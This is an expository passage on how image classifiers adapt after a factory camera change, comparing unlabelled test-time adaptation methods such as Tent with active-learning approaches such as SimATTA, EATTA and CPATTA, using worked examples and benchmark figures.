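Entropy falls as a score moves away from zero, whether the score is positive or negative. Lowering the entropy of the prediction for a single image therefore pushes its score further from zero without changing its sign, whether or not the answer is correct.

But all the pictures in a batch share the same b. Suppose that b is added directly to the score, and that three parts have scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, so the network classifies the first two as sound and the third as defective. With η = 1, one step raises b by about 0.10, and the scores become 2.10, 1.10 and −0.40. After five steps the third score is above zero, and the network classifies that part as sound too. This corrects an error if the part is sound and only looked defective because of the new camera, but introduces one if the part is cracked. Real step sizes are thousands of times smaller, and Tent also changes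 a. A factory should still be careful, because when 98% of parts are sound, their effect on b can push the scores of the few defective parts above zero.

On the standard ImageNet-C test, Tent reduced ResNet-50's error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new normalisation statistics alone. A network trained to read digits in photographs of house numbers misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent cut that to 10.0%. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of house-number digits, which left Tent few correct predictions to build on, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

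Many later methods are designed to be more selective. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a 2024 survey, describes evidence that learning from high-entropy images can do harm, and the risk that errors build up as a network keeps adapting.

Mixing pictures from different sources also weakens Tent. Hao and colleagues, who used Tent for the repair step in Nazar, tested it with a ResNet-50 on pictures that were either undamaged or had one of 16 kinds of artificial damage. Average accuracy was 38.7% without adaptation, 42.4% with a single copy adapted to all the pictures, and 61.5% with a separate copy for each kind of damage. This comparison assumed that the kind of damage was always known. The copy for fog scored 66.7% on foggy pictures but only 26.8% on undamaged ones. A factory that runs old and new cameras side by side should therefore keep a separate set of adjustments for each.

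### Training on the model's own labels

A classifier can also label the new pictures itself and then train on those labels, known as pseudo-labels. Developers usually keep only the labels given with high confidence. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, on small pictures with severe artificial damage, training on pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 15.7%. New normalisation statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%.

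This method again assumes that confident answers are mostly right, so systematic errors are a danger. If a certain type of crack looks like clean metal to the classifier on the new camera, it will label those pictures "sound" with high confidence. Training on those labels then teaches it to ignore that type of crack.

Camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves in front of them, show both this failure and a way around it. Animals appear rarely, but pictures of the empty background are plentiful. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system that stores cut-outs of animals from old photographs in which people have already identified the species. It pastes these onto recent backgrounds from the new site and retrains the classifier on the results. Each new image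 takes its label from the pasted animal, so the label is certain to be right.

WildFiT keeps each animal roughly where it stood in its original photograph, puts nocturnal animals into night scenes and adds several zebras at once, since they live in herds. It tests the classifier on newly made pictures and retrains it only if accuracy has dropped. It also mixes in older backgrounds and rarely seen species to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data lowers accuracy on earlier data. In a test that replayed 37 days of pictures, the whole process used about as much energy as three AA batteries hold.

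The table gives average accuracy at new sites in three collections of wildlife photographs.

| Method | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Training on human labels for the same pictures | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| WildFiT | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

In a separate test on the second collection, the classifier scored 70.0% without adaptation, so training it on its own predicted labels probably made it worse.

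WildFiT's lead over human labels seriously challenges the case for asking people to label new images, but the comparison was narrow. The human labels covered a limited number of animal pictures from each new site, and some species hardly appeared in them. WildFiT could draw on stored images of every species, which people had labelled earlier. A system that combined those images with some new human labels might have done better than either approach, but the comparison didn't include one.

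The shifts were also in place, season and weather rather than camera hardware. If the factory pasted old pictures of cracks onto new pictures of sound parts, the cracks would carry the old camera's noise and sharpening, and the classifier might learn to spot those traces instead of the cracks. If the new camera were too coarse to show hairline cracks, the training pictures would contain cracks that never appear in real pictures. The engineers would first have to imitate the new camera's effect on each crack, which requires knowing what that effect is.

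### The best method depends on the shift

Tent and early competing methods were developed when most classifiers were fairly small networks with a fixed list of labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. CLIP converts a picture and a short description of each label into lists of numbers, and chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's.

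This gives developers more to adjust. Niu and colleagues list methods that change the normalisation layers, the text prompts, small added modules, the input images or the entire network. Huang and colleagues tested such methods on three main kinds of shift: "natural" shifts, including sketches and artworks; fine-grained tasks, including telling apart car models or pet breeds; and corrupted images from ImageNet-C. The table shows average accuracy for a few of the methods.

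| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Fine-grained tasks | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The numbers that represent each label | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Its estimate of how common each label is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using selected evidence | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

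A different method did best on each kind of shift. TPS gained almost six points on the natural shifts but only two on damaged pictures, while DeYO gained more than nine points on damaged pictures and almost nothing elsewhere. Huang and colleagues suggest that blur and noise disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control.

A camera change most resembles the damaged pictures, so a factory might choose DeYO. But CLIP scores 66.7% on undamaged ImageNet pictures, so DeYO recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the damage. The damage is probably harsher than a typical camera change, but the result still isn't evidence that a factory could install a very different camera and rely on the software to adapt.

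Huang and colleagues also found support for the idea behind Tent. Across batches of pictures, the correlation between average entropy and accuracy was −0.93, so CLIP was less accurate when its predictions were less certain. But this didn't make continuous adaptation safe. TPT, for example, adjusts the text prompt and normally starts afresh with each picture. When the team let its changes accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended at around 3%. Our factory photographs 2,000 parts in a few hours. Regular resets prevented the worst of this, but they also discard what the system has learned.

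Changing the step size also changed accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 points for TPS. Researchers can find the best setting because they have the correct labels, but a factory that adapts without labels has no direct way to tell a good setting from a bad one.

### Two factories with identical pictures

Better methods may solve some of these problems. They can't solve the one that remains when the pictures themselves don't determine the answer.

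Two hypothetical factories install the same new camera. In each, 40 of every 1,000 parts look dark in the new pictures, 920 look medium grey and 40 look bright. Only the dark parts are defective in the first factory, and only the bright parts in the second. Both factories have the same old labelled pictures and the same share of defective parts, 4%.

Any method that relies on the old data and the new unlabelled pictures receives exactly the same information in both places, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Its possible results, in mistakes per 1,000 parts, are these:

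| What the classifier rejects | Mistakes in the first factory | Mistakes in the second factory |
|---|---|---|
| Dark parts | 0 | 80 |
| Bright parts | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

Whichever label a classifier gives a dark or bright part, that label is wrong in one of the two factories, so its two error rates always add up to at least 8%. More unlabelled images or a larger network wouldn't lower that minimum. Entropy can't distinguish the factories either, because a classifier that confidently rejects dark parts has the same low entropy in both. KS(conf) and any accuracy estimate made from unlabelled images alone would also give the same result in both.

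*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* states that someone who knows the full source distribution and the distribution of target images can estimate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) in the target. The factories fail this condition because two possibilities remain. An engineer could rule one out by assuming that defects that looked dark on the old camera still look dark on the new one. That is often reasonable, but a change of lighting could make it false, since a scratch can look dark under a lamp that shines straight down and bright under one that shines from the side.

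A classifier could also return more than one label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, points out that guaranteeing the correct label is among those returned takes no target labels, since the classifier can return every label. That answer gives the factory no information. If both the pictures and their relation to the labels may have changed, engineers who want a useful guarantee have to measure it on labelled target pictures or add an assumption.

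A pretrained model can supply some of the missing knowledge. It may have learned from captions that scorched metal is usually dark, which would favour the first factory. That information still comes from people, because they wrote the captions. Pretraining helps most with things that people often photograph and describe. In Huang and colleagues' study, CLIP recognised 88% of pictures of pet breeds without any adaptation but only 24% of pictures of aircraft models, and the best adaptation method raised the aircraft figure to just 27%. CLIP is small by current standards, and newer models may have learned far more about aircraft and metal. But their training data is unlikely to include a caption about how this factory's defects look under its new lamp, whereas an inspector could tell the two factories apart by examining one dark part.

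## What is interactive learning, and why might it help?

In interactive learning, the model's questions or actions affect what information it receives next. For example, the factory's classifier could pick the ten new photographs it is least sure about, an inspector could label them, and engineers could retrain it on those labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) contrasts this with passive learning, in which a learner gets a fixed set of labelled examples and can't influence which ones.

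Learning from human labels isn't always interactive. If inspectors label 500 randomly chosen photographs every month and engineers retrain the classifier on them, the classifier's output doesn't affect which photographs the inspectors see. Adaptation without labels isn't interactive either. Tent adjusts a network using its own predictions, but those predictions don't affect which photograph comes next.

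### Forms of interaction

| Form | What the factory's system does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting labels (active learning) | Chooses photographs for an inspector to label | The correct label for each one |
| Right-or-wrong feedback | Shows an inspector its own answer | "Right" or "wrong" |
| Questions in words | Asks whether the dark streaks in the new pictures are scratches or shadows | An answer that may apply to many pictures |
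| Deferring to a person | Leaves a doubtful part for an inspector to decide | A decision on that part |
| Acting to get a better view | Switches on a side lamp or changes the exposure | Another picture |

Right-or-wrong feedback takes an inspector less effort than a full label but can contain less information. With two possible labels, "wrong" identifies the correct one, but with ten types of defect, it leaves nine possibilities.

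Deferring helps immediately because a person decides the difficult cases. But unless engineers also train the classifier on those decisions, it never improves and the inspectors have to keep making them.

Acting is the only form of interactive learning that can add detail to the picture. For instance, taking a closer photograph might show hairline cracks that the new camera otherwise misses.

### The argument in four premises

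The case for interactive learning after a camera change depends on four premises:

1. The system or its engineers notice the change.
2. Someone can give the right answers.
3. A few answers are enough, because a camera change is simple.
4. Learning from those answers doesn't damage the rest of the model.

If all four premises are true, a little human effort can provide information that unlabelled pictures can't, such as whether the dark parts or the bright ones are defective. However, there is a serious objection to each premise.

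### Noticing unfamiliar pictures

A classifier that flags images for review only when its confidence is low won't flag its confident mistakes. The blood-cell classifiers described earlier made many such mistakes after the equipment and laboratory changed. If a new camera makes cracked metal look clean, a classifier that inspects metal parts may pass every cracked one without flagging any for review.

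Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that AI systems should learn to ask for help when an input is unfamiliar or they are uncertain, and do something safe while they wait. In the factory, the system could divert the part into a tray. Plaut considers three alternatives inadequate. Developers can't cover every future situation in training. A system can't always generalise correctly either, because its training data may fit several rules. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't tell from its training whether it may break a vase that now stands there. Constant supervision would take too many people, and they might react too slowly.

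Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this idea mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their system receives T inputs in sequence. For each one, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding disaster at that step, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of avoiding disaster. The system's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

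They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any system that asks about a vanishing share of inputs has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. This means that, in the worst case, the system almost certainly causes a disaster that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions and makes the safe action in each region unrelated to the safe actions in the others. The system never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there.

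The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The second is that advice carries over between similar inputs, so that using the mentor's answer for input x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most L × (distance between x and x′), for some constant L. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor gave the answer the algorithm is about to give. Under these assumptions, both its regret and the share of inputs it asks about approach zero.

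The theorem's upper bound on the share of parts the algorithm asks about can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each part, the bound after T parts is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. After a million parts, that factor is 10% for n = 1, 72% for n = 10 and 97% for n = 100. Image classifiers commonly use hundreds of features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the factory a useful reduction in questions, although the algorithm may do better in practice than the bound.

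*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change what happens later. In these settings, the algorithm's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of how similar two situations are, which is unrealistic.

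An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows that unfamiliar situations can be hard to recognise. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to an expert, and compared several rules for when it should do so. Two of the more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low worked better, but Plaut describes even the best results as moderate.

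The factory's problem is easier in one respect, since its engineers know when they installed the camera. In the first few days, they can have an inspector check a random sample of 100 parts, however confident the classifier is. If the classifier labels them all correctly, its error rate is probably below 3%. But if 4% of parts are cracked, the sample would contain only about four cracked parts, so it would reveal little about what share of cracked parts the classifier misses.

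### Finding someone who knows the answer

An inspector who works from the new photographs will label a cracked part "sound" if the crack doesn't show, and the classifier will learn from the wrong label. The factory can avoid this by giving the inspector the part itself. The label will then be right, but it can't help the classifier separate parts whose pictures look the same, as with the coarse camera described earlier. The factory could still use such labels to estimate how often a clean-looking picture hides a crack, and might then decide to inspect those parts in another way.

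The right person must also be available. A system that asks about 1% of 10,000 parts a day needs 100 answers a day, and a company with fifty such systems needs 5,000. Plaut replies that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy systems that people can't partly supervise. That is a good reason not to use the classifier without help, but it doesn't make help available. Plaut also concedes that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy such systems anyway.

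### How many answers a cutoff needs

The simple program described earlier rejects a coated part as burnt if the average pixel value in one patch is below 117. With a new camera that collects 20% less light, the correct cutoff is about 106. An engineer who knows the cause can calculate this cutoff without labels. If nobody knows the cause, a few answers can be enough to find the cutoff, because it is the only number that has to change.

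The factory has 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the new camera. The 40 darkest show burnt parts, but the engineers don't know that number. They sort the photographs from darkest to brightest and repeatedly ask an inspector about the middle one of those still in doubt.

| Question | Position (1 is darkest) | Answer | Possible number of burnt parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Sound | 0–499 |
| 2 | 250 | Sound | 0–249 |
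| 3 | 125 | Sound | 0–124 |
| 4 | 63 | Sound | 0–62 |
| 5 | 31 | Burnt | 31–62 |
| 6 | 47 | Sound | 31–46 |
| 7 | 39 | Burnt | 39–46 |

After seven answers, any cutoff that fits them mislabels at most 7 of the 1,000 parts, which is less than 1%.

Each answer halves the possibilities, so finding the cutoff to within a share ε of the parts takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For ε = 1%, this is 6.6, or 7 in practice. Random labels are much less efficient because only those near the cutoff help to locate it. With n random labels, the nearest labelled photograph on each side of the cutoff is typically about 1/n of the parts away, so the engineers would need on the order of 100 labels to get within 1%. Seven random photographs would contain no burnt part 75% of the time. To get within 0.1%, the factory would need about 10 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones. Zhu gives this kind of search as the standard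 example of active learning exponentially reducing the number of labels needed.

### When the advantage disappears

The search above relies on every answer being correct. If the inspector mistakenly calls the photograph at position 500 burnt, the engineers will reject at least half of all parts. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in seven answers is 52%. The engineers could ask five inspectors each question and take the majority answer. This requires 35 answers, but if the inspectors' errors are independent, all seven majority answers are correct 94% of the time.

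*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) summarises results from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen on when this repair works. The exponential saving remains if the chance of a wrong answer stays below some fixed level under 50% and the best possible rule is among those the engineers are considering. If either condition fails, the saving can disappear.

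Suppose some photographs are so ambiguous that inspectors call them burnt either 51% or 49% of the time. To find out which, the factory needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, or 10,000 for ε = 1%. Choosing the questions carefully doesn't help, because every answer about these photographs is nearly a coin toss. Kääriäinen proved that on the order of 1/ε² answers can be needed even when every answer is correct, if no available rule classifies every photograph correctly. This could happen if burnt parts also differ from sound ones in texture, so that no brightness cutoff separates them.

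Active learning can still reduce the number of labels needed in these cases, though not exponentially. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the leading term in the number of labels required is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best available rule's error rate. The saving may therefore be large if that rule misclassifies 2% of parts, and small if it is barely better than guessing. The leading term matters most when engineers want very high accuracy and have many labels, so the result doesn't show how much a factory would gain from its first 20 labels.

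A halving search also works only if the pictures are in a useful order. Suppose a defect produces pixel values in a narrow band that contains 1% of the parts, with sound parts on both sides. If the inspector says "sound", the engineers don't know whether the band is higher or lower, so they may need about 100 questions just to find one defective part.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains the difference with a quantity called the star number. It shows that, with noise-free answers, active learning has a clear advantage when the star number is much smaller than d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of pictures that the available rules can label in every possible combination. The star number is the largest number of pictures for which, starting from one rule, we can change any single picture's label and no others by switching to another available rule. For a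 single cutoff, d is 1 and the star number is 2, far below d/ε, which is 100 when ε = 1%. For narrow bands, the star number has no limit, because a small enough band can change any one picture's label without changing the others.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studied classifiers that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. If the rarer class makes up a share p of the examples and the answers may be noisy, any learner needs at least on the order of 1/p or 1/ε queries, whichever is smaller, mainly to find examples of that class. If 4% of parts are cracked and ε = 1%, the smaller value is 25. The paper's method also needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features. These results assume that the data follow a bell curve, and real pictures may not.

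Whether a few answers are enough therefore depends on what the update has to change. Correcting exposure and colour might mean adjusting only a handful of numbers. A new lens, sensor and ISP together may alter thousands of features, and a classifier that has to relearn a separate weight for each one will need far more labels. The best argument that a few answers could still be enough is that one camera alters all its pictures in related ways, so a small adjustment might correct many features together. We can't establish from theory alone that this works for a real network.

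Deferring to a person can restore the exponential saving under noise. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.49 for deferring, slightly less than the average penalty for guessing. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that a number of labels proportional to log²(1/ε) is then enough to learn a single cutoff, whatever the noise, and that the classifier does almost as well as the best cutoff that never defers. Zhu developed computationally efficient versions and extended the idea to neural networks. But the bound on the number of labels also grows with 1/(0.5 − c)², where c is the penalty for deferring. That factor is 10,000 for c = 0.49 and about 6 for c = 0.1, so the guarantee is much more useful if an inspection costs much less than a mistake.

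### Choosing between two readings of the data

One answer can be more useful if it shows which rule the classifier should use, instead of only giving the label for one picture. A benchmark of ambiguous images tests part of this idea. Its labelled photographs show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". A classifier could learn to read either the word or the expression and do equally well on these pictures. The unlabelled set also includes conflicting pictures, such as a smiling face marked "SAD".

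The task is to produce two classifiers from both sets, one for words and one for expressions. The system could then show a person one conflicting picture, ask for the correct label, and keep the classifier that gives that label. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on pictures divided equally among the four combinations of word and expression. A system that produced the word classifier twice would score 75%, since one copy would always be right and the other would be right on half the pictures. The task gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer in the unlabelled set.

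One of the factory's two earlier classifiers relies mostly on a crack's dark line, and the other on its bright edges. They would disagree about cracked parts photographed by the camera that doesn't sharpen images. An inspector could tell which one is right by examining one such part.

This works only if one of the two classifiers is right. The benchmark has exactly two clean features by design, whereas a camera change might leave dozens of plausible rules or make all of them wrong. A program might also do well by sorting the pictures into four groups, which would be less impressive than recognising an unexpected ambiguity. The benchmark scores only the two classifiers, so it doesn't test whether a system asks when it should.

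### Updating without damaging the model

Training on a few new labels can cause catastrophic forgetting. If an inspector labels 20 new photographs and none shows a rare type of corrosion, the classifier may get worse at recognising it. Once the old camera is gone, the classifier no longer needs to be accurate on that camera's pictures, but it still needs to recognise the same defects. The usual remedy is to train on old and new examples together.

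Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, analysed this mixture. In their setting, a model receives a stream of unlabelled pictures, chooses some for a person to label within a fixed label budget, and updates itself as it goes. Theorem 1 bounds the resulting error. In the simplest case, with one source and one target, let s be the share of labelled training examples that come from the source, and w the weight that training gives to them. The classifier's error on the target exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most

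wA + √(w²/s + (1 − w)²/(1 − s)) × B

A grows with the divergence between source and target (D in Ben-David and colleagues' bound) and with the lowest combined error (λ). B reflects the uncertainty from a limited number of labelled examples. The bound for the source is the same except that (1 − w)A replaces wA. Giving more weight to new labels therefore tightens the bound for the new camera and loosens it for the old one.

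If the weight equals the share (w = s), the square root equals 1 and the target bound is sA + B. With 19 old examples for every new one, this is 0.95A + B, compared with A + B with no new labels. This comparison proves Theorem 2, which states that some choice of weight always gives a smaller upper bound with labelled target examples than without them.

A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error. Suppose A is 0.4, B is 0.2, and the new labels lower the bound from 0.60 to 0.58. The actual excess error could still rise from 0.05 to 0.08 without contradicting the theorem. The bound is also loose. With 2,000 labelled examples and a VC dimension of 100, B alone is about 0.91 at 95% certainty. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examples should be at least comparable to the VC dimension, and suggest that fine-tuning a network is roughly like learning a much simpler model.

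Theorem 2 also compares using new labels with training on the source alone, so it doesn't prove that new labels do better than Tent or other methods that use no labels. It doesn't show any benefit from choosing which pictures to label either, because the proof assumes the labelled pictures are drawn at random from each set of conditions, whereas the proposed algorithm selects the ones the model is uncertain about.

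Many companies can't keep or share their old training pictures. Gui and colleagues instead use new pictures on which the original model has low entropy, meaning its predictions are confident, and label them with those predictions. They prove that including these pictures gives a smaller upper bound on the source error if the selected pictures resemble the source more closely than the full set of new pictures does. This condition may fail after a camera change that makes a classifier confidently wrong. Training would then reinforce the mistakes that the inspector's answers were meant to correct, as it can with other pseudo-labels.

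## How many human answers does adaptation need in experiments?

In benchmark tests, fewer than 300 labels have raised a classifier's accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points over adaptation without labels. The gain is much smaller when adaptation without labels already recovers most of the lost accuracy. Most of the gain comes from having any labels at all, and labelling randomly chosen pictures often works nearly as well as labelling carefully chosen ones. In all these tests, the dataset's stored correct labels stood in for a person's answers.

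### How SimATTA chooses its questions

SimATTA is the algorithm that Gui and colleagues built on their theorems about mixing old and new labels. It keeps two copies of the classifier. The original copy never changes, while the working copy learns as pictures arrive. For each batch of, say, 100 pictures, SimATTA does the following:

1. The working copy labels every picture, and the user gets these labels.
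2. If the original copy's entropy for a picture is very low, SimATTA stores the picture with the original copy's label. These pictures stand in for the old training data.
3. If the working copy's entropy for a picture is above a second threshold, the picture becomes a candidate for a human label.
4. SimATTA sorts the candidates into groups with similar features, together with the pictures that a person has already labelled.
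5. A group that contains a labelled picture needs no new label. In every other group, a person labels the picture nearest the centre.
6. The working copy trains on all the stored pictures until the loss stops falling.

The threshold for step 3 is an entropy of 0.01. With two labels and natural logarithms, that is a confidence of about 99.9%, so a picture can count as uncertain even when the classifier is almost sure of its label. The threshold for step 2 is stricter, and on one of the test collections it corresponds to a confidence above 99.999%.

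Suppose an inspector has already labelled one photograph of a scratch and one of a dent, and 14 of the next 100 photographs are candidates for labelling. Six resemble the scratch, three resemble the dent, and five resemble neither, so the inspector labels one of those five. If the scratch photograph previously represented 30 photographs, it now counts as 36 the next time SimATTA forms groups. This keeps a new batch from splitting up the old groups. The number of groups grows by one to three per batch, but engineers can't tell in advance how many groups will be new, so they can set a maximum number of labels but not an exact one.

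### What a few hundred labels achieved

Gui and colleagues tested SimATTA on PACS, a collection of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the photographs and then gave it the other three styles as a stream. They also used VLCS, which has 10,729 photographs in five classes from four research collections. Here they trained the network on one collection and adapted it to the other three.

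On PACS, accuracy averaged 84% with SimATTA and 57% with Tent, which minimises entropy without labels. SimATTA used 223 labels in one run and 267 in another, with the pictures in a different order. On VLCS, it used 272 and 262 labels, and accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 44% for Tent. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, accuracy averaged 63% with SimATTA, capped at 300 labels, and 51% with Tent.

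These scores come from testing the adapted network on pictures that had already passed through the system. Accuracy was lower while the pictures were arriving, between 71% and 77% when PACS came one style at a time. A factory would get this lower accuracy during the first days.

Most of the accuracy gain came from the first labels. When the three new VLCS collections arrived mixed together, average accuracy rose from 41% to 67% with the first 71 labels, then to only 74% with the next 191.

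Labels for one shift didn't always help with another. In VLCS, 79 labels from the first new collection also raised accuracy on the two collections still to come, from 41% to 55% and from 49% to 66%. In PACS, 75 labels for paintings raised accuracy on cartoons from 28% to 48% but lowered it on sketches from 43% to 33%. If a factory replaces its camera twice, labels from the first change might therefore help with the second, but the factory can't rely on that.

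### One label per batch, or fewer

SimATTA has a small total label budget, but some later methods need human labels at a steady rate for as long as the system runs. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) proposes EATTA, which uses at most one label per batch of 64 pictures. At one label per batch, a factory that photographs 10,000 parts a day would need 156 labels a day. By the end of the second day, it would have used more labels than SimATTA did in any of the PACS and VLCS runs above.

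EATTA adds a little random noise to each picture's features and measures how much the probability of the predicted label changes. It gives the picture with the largest change to a person to label. The idea is that such a picture lies between the familiar and the unfamiliar, so the network can learn from it in a single step. EATTA also favours classes that nobody has labelled recently.

A single label can easily have too much influence. The network is often wrong about the picture chosen for labelling, so the human label changes its parameters a lot, while the unlabelled pictures it is confident about barely change them. EATTA therefore weights each change in proportion to the size of the other. If the label's change has size 9 and the unlabelled pictures' change has size 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and both changes end up at size 1.8.

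*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) addresses when to request a label as well as which picture to choose. The system counts the low-entropy predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches. The reasoning is that a correction is more reliable when the network is already roughly adapted. If the system has used fewer labels than its budget allows, it accepts lower counts. For example, if the target is one label for every two batches, the system should have used 50 labels after 100 batches. If it has used only 44, a correction period of 60 batches raises the rate to 0.5 + 6/60 = 0.6, so the next batch's count needs to rank only in the top 60% to trigger a request.

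From the batch, the system picks the picture for which the network's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a slowly updated average of its recent versions. The network's prediction for that picture is still changing, so a label may have more effect.

The table gives a ResNet-50's error rates on the most heavily damaged pictures in ImageNet-C, for both methods and for methods without labels. In the middle column, the network goes through all 15 kinds of damage without being reset. In the last column, it is reset to its original state before each new kind. ETA, like Tent, minimises entropy without labels, but it skips pictures that seem unreliable.

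| Method | Labels per 64 pictures | Continuous stream | Fresh start for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| EATTA | 1 | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| EATTA | 3 | 51.9% | 51.5% |

A single camera change is more like the last column, where labels barely helped. EATTA with one label per batch made slightly more mistakes than ETA did with none, and three labels per batch improved on ETA by only half a point. In the continuous stream, where errors can build up over many shifts, one label per batch lowered the error rate by about three points. That gain disappeared with one label for every three batches, when EATTA's error rate was 56.8%, about the same as ETA's.

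Labels helped more when the change went beyond damage to the picture. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, a vision transformer had an error rate of 48.8% with ETA and 42.6% with WISE-ATTA at one label per batch. The large gains from labels on PACS and VLCS fit the same pattern. On VLCS, Tent raised average accuracy only from 41% to 44%. On PACS, Tent raised it from 43% to 57%, but SimATTA was still 27 points more accurate than Tent.

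### Chosen labels against random ones

The theorems behind SimATTA don't cover how it chooses pictures, so only experiments can show whether its selection method helps. Gui and colleagues compared it with training on labels for 300 randomly chosen pictures, and SimATTA led by only 1.8 points on PACS, 2.8 on VLCS and 1.7 on Office-Home. It used somewhat fewer human labels but also trained on pictures with machine-made labels, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. On VLCS, the lead came mainly from one collection, and random selection did about a point better on another.

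Wang and Ding more cleanly isolated the effect of which picture gets labeled. In their main comparison, on the continuous stream, EATTA had an error rate of 53.8%, and a baseline that labels one random picture per batch had 60.6%. When they kept the rest of EATTA but chose the picture at random, the error rate was 54.7%. So 5.9 of the 6.8 points came from how EATTA trains on the label, mainly from balancing the influence of labeled and unlabeled pictures.

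A poor selection rule can be worse than having no rule. Choosing the picture with the highest entropy, a common rule in active learning, raised the error rate to 61.6%. Wang and Ding argue that the network can't learn from such difficult pictures in one step. On PACS and VLCS, by contrast, using the 300 highest-entropy pictures gave results one or two points better than using 300 random ones, perhaps because the network could train on them repeatedly.

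The best evidence for careful selection comes from *CPATTA* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which uses conformal prediction to turn a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. Suppose the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.3 on 90% of a few hundred labelled source pictures. For a new picture, the set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the new picture came from the same distribution as the source pictures, the set would contain the correct label about 90% of the time. A picture with two or three plausible labels is more doubtful than a picture with one.

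A camera change breaks the condition for that guarantee, because the old pictures no longer represent the new ones. CPATTA is designed to compensate by checking how often its sets contain the working copy's prediction and adjusting the cutoff. It uses a smoother measure of doubt than the number of labels in the set, and sends the three most doubtful pictures in each batch to a person. The most certain pictures keep the original network's labels. If a detector finds a new kind of picture, CPATTA temporarily requests more labels.

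The table compares CPATTA with a version that selected pictures at random. Both could use at most 300 labels for PACS and VLCS and 3,000 for Tiny-ImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C with 200 classes. The figures are accuracies after adaptation and include the source pictures.

| Collection | Random selection | CPATTA |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 78.4% | 87.1% |
| VLCS | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 41.0% | 44.6% |

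The gains of seven to nine points on PACS and VLCS are far larger than those in the other comparisons. However, Shi and colleagues don't say whether the random version also chose its machine-labelled pictures at random. If it did, many of those labels would have been wrong, and part of the gain would come from avoiding them rather than from asking better questions.

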